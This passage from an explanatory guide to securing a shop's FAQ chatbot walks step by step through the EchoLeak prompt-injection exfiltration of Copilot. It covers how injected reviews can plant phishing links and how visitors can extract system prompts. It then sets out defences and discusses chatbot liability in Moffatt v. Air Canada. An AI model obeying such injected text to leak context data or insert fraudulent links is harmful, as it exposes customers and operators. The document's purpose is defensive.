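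2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search puts the email in the context window alongside internal documents.
3. Copilot writes an image address containing sensitive details. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary Markdown links but misses a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
4. The browser loads the image. Its rules block unknown websites but allow a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, and this service passes the details on to the attacker.

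According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which attackers could use prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. Blogger Simon Willison (2025) instead describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. More unusually, the employee didn't have to click on anything.

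*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) warns that the technique may also work on other chatbots that retrieve documents. For the returns assistant, the damage would depend on what the context window holds. Most of that is text anyone can read on the shop's website, so leaking it would harm nobody. The attack would matter if the software added the names and orders of logged-in customers, if a customer described an injury from a faulty kettle, or if someone had uploaded an internal document to the knowledge base.

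A remote image lets the assistant send data externally even though it has no tool for doing so. If the context also contains private data and a hostile review, all three conditions for a leak are met. Even without private data, loading the image reveals the visitor's IP address to the attacker. Blocking remote images has little downside for the shop, since few FAQ answers need a picture and the code can add a stored one to those that do.

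### Links to fraudulent pages

A malicious link works only if the customer clicks on it, but she has good reason to trust a link in the shop's own chat window. Its visible text may be "our returns page" while it leads to a copy of the shop's login page on another website. The attacker doesn't need private data in the context window, because the customer types in her password or card number herself. For a simple FAQ chatbot, such links are probably a greater danger than a leaked context.

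The software can look for web addresses in each reply and keep only those on a list of permitted destinations, such as the shop's own site and the courier's tracking page. It has to compare the full domain name, since an attacker can register a domain that contains the shop's name. It also has to remove forbidden addresses written as plain text, which a customer could copy. Many chat windows display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the check must finish before an address becomes a working link.

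Some websites forward visitors to any address in a link, much as the Teams service forwarded requests in EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend following these redirects to their destination before displaying the link. A simpler method is to have the model return a label and the code insert the link stored under that label.

The list also blocks useful links that nobody thought to add, such as one to a manufacturer's manual. Phone numbers and email addresses need a similar check, because a fake helpline can deceive a customer as easily as a fake refund page.

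### Limiting what the browser may load

A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page. The rules list where the browser may load scripts and images from, and can forbid scripts written into the page itself. They provide a second barrier if a developer forgets to escape a reply.

Reddy and Gujral recommend blocking everything by default and allowing only the site's own sources. Such strict rules could break the scripts that online shops often load from other companies for payments or visitor statistics. A shop could put the chat window in a separate frame with its own, stricter policy.

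The table shows what to expect from each control, based on how browsers work rather than on an experiment. Reddy and Gujral published a similar table for EchoLeak, but they ran no tests either.

| Control | Script in the reply | Remote image | Fraudulent link | False sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text display | Blocked | Blocked | No longer clickable, but the customer can copy it | No effect |
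| Escaped HTML, with Markdown still on | Mostly blocked | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| List of permitted addresses | No effect | Blocked if the list covers images | Blocked unless an approved site forwards visitors | No effect |
| No remote images | No effect | Blocked | No effect | No effect |
| Strict CSP | Mostly blocked | Blocked unless an approved site forwards requests | No effect | No effect |
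| Code displays approved passages verbatim | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Only an outdated or badly chosen passage |

### Keeping secrets out of the context window

The controls on images and links don't help when the attacker is the visitor, who can read a leaked secret directly in the chat. Visitors can often extract the system prompt, so it shouldn't contain passwords, access keys, unpublished discount codes or private phone numbers. If the chatbot needs a password to look something up, its code can use the password without showing it to the model.

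The same applies to the knowledge base. Before uploading a document, staff can ask whether they would publish it on the website.

Customers' own details are harder to keep out. The software can recognize card numbers and email addresses by their patterns and replace them with placeholders before the model receives a message. This is harder with details that follow no such pattern, such as a description of an injury. Masking can also remove information the assistant needs, although a question about the returns policy rarely depends on an email address.

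### Liability for a false statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, shows that an operator can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. The case did not involve prompt injection.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to give the reduced fare.

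To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care and had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. Moffatt also had to show that he had reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chat. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

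Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision, so it is only a limited guide to how a court would rule. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the false answer may have been a stored reply that staff had written.

The same reasoning might apply to the hostile review. The shop could argue that the reviewer invented the rule about kettles, and the customer could answer that the shop was careless to copy strangers' reviews into its knowledge base without precautions. The tribunal didn't have to consider such a case. A visitor who manipulated the assistant into promising a refund would have a weaker claim, because they would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on the promise.

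The shop would need its logs to tell these cases apart, since anyone can fake a screenshot. In 2026, viral posts claimed that McDonald's customer-service chatbot would write program code. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, a source familiar with the matter said an internal investigation found no evidence of this. Chipotle said that a similar post about its own chatbot was Photoshopped. The article does accept that users misused Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to get answers unrelated to shopping in late 2025 and early 2026.

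### The false sentence that remains

For answers about refunds and deadlines, the safest choice is to have the code display approved passages verbatim. Each passage has to include any exceptions, because an accurate quotation that omits them can still mislead.

A less restrictive option is to keep the model's answer and show the policy below it, so that a careful customer can notice a contradiction. A link to the policy offers less protection. In Moffatt's case, the link to the correct page did not prevent the misunderstanding, and the tribunal did not accept it as a defence.

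When the assistant writes its own answers, the shop can't rule out false statements. An injected review could make it recommend a rival's kettle. The list of permitted addresses would remove a link to the rival's shop but leave the recommendation. Blocking replies that name the rival would also block a useful answer about whether the rival's filters fit the shop's jugs.

Code can compare the numbers in a reply with those in the policy and catch "3 days" where the policy has "30 days". This check would miss a false claim that the shop doesn't take kettles back, because the claim contains no number. An output classifier would probably miss it too.

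False promises often come to light because customers ask the business to honour them, as Moffatt did. A customer who believes a false refusal may keep the kettle and never complain. Random checks are unlikely to find such replies. In the earlier example, six of 2,000 replies a month were false, so reading 100 at random would give the shop only about a one in four chance of seeing any of them. Staff would do better to read the replies about returns for which the search retrieved a customer's text, provided the log records who wrote each passage.
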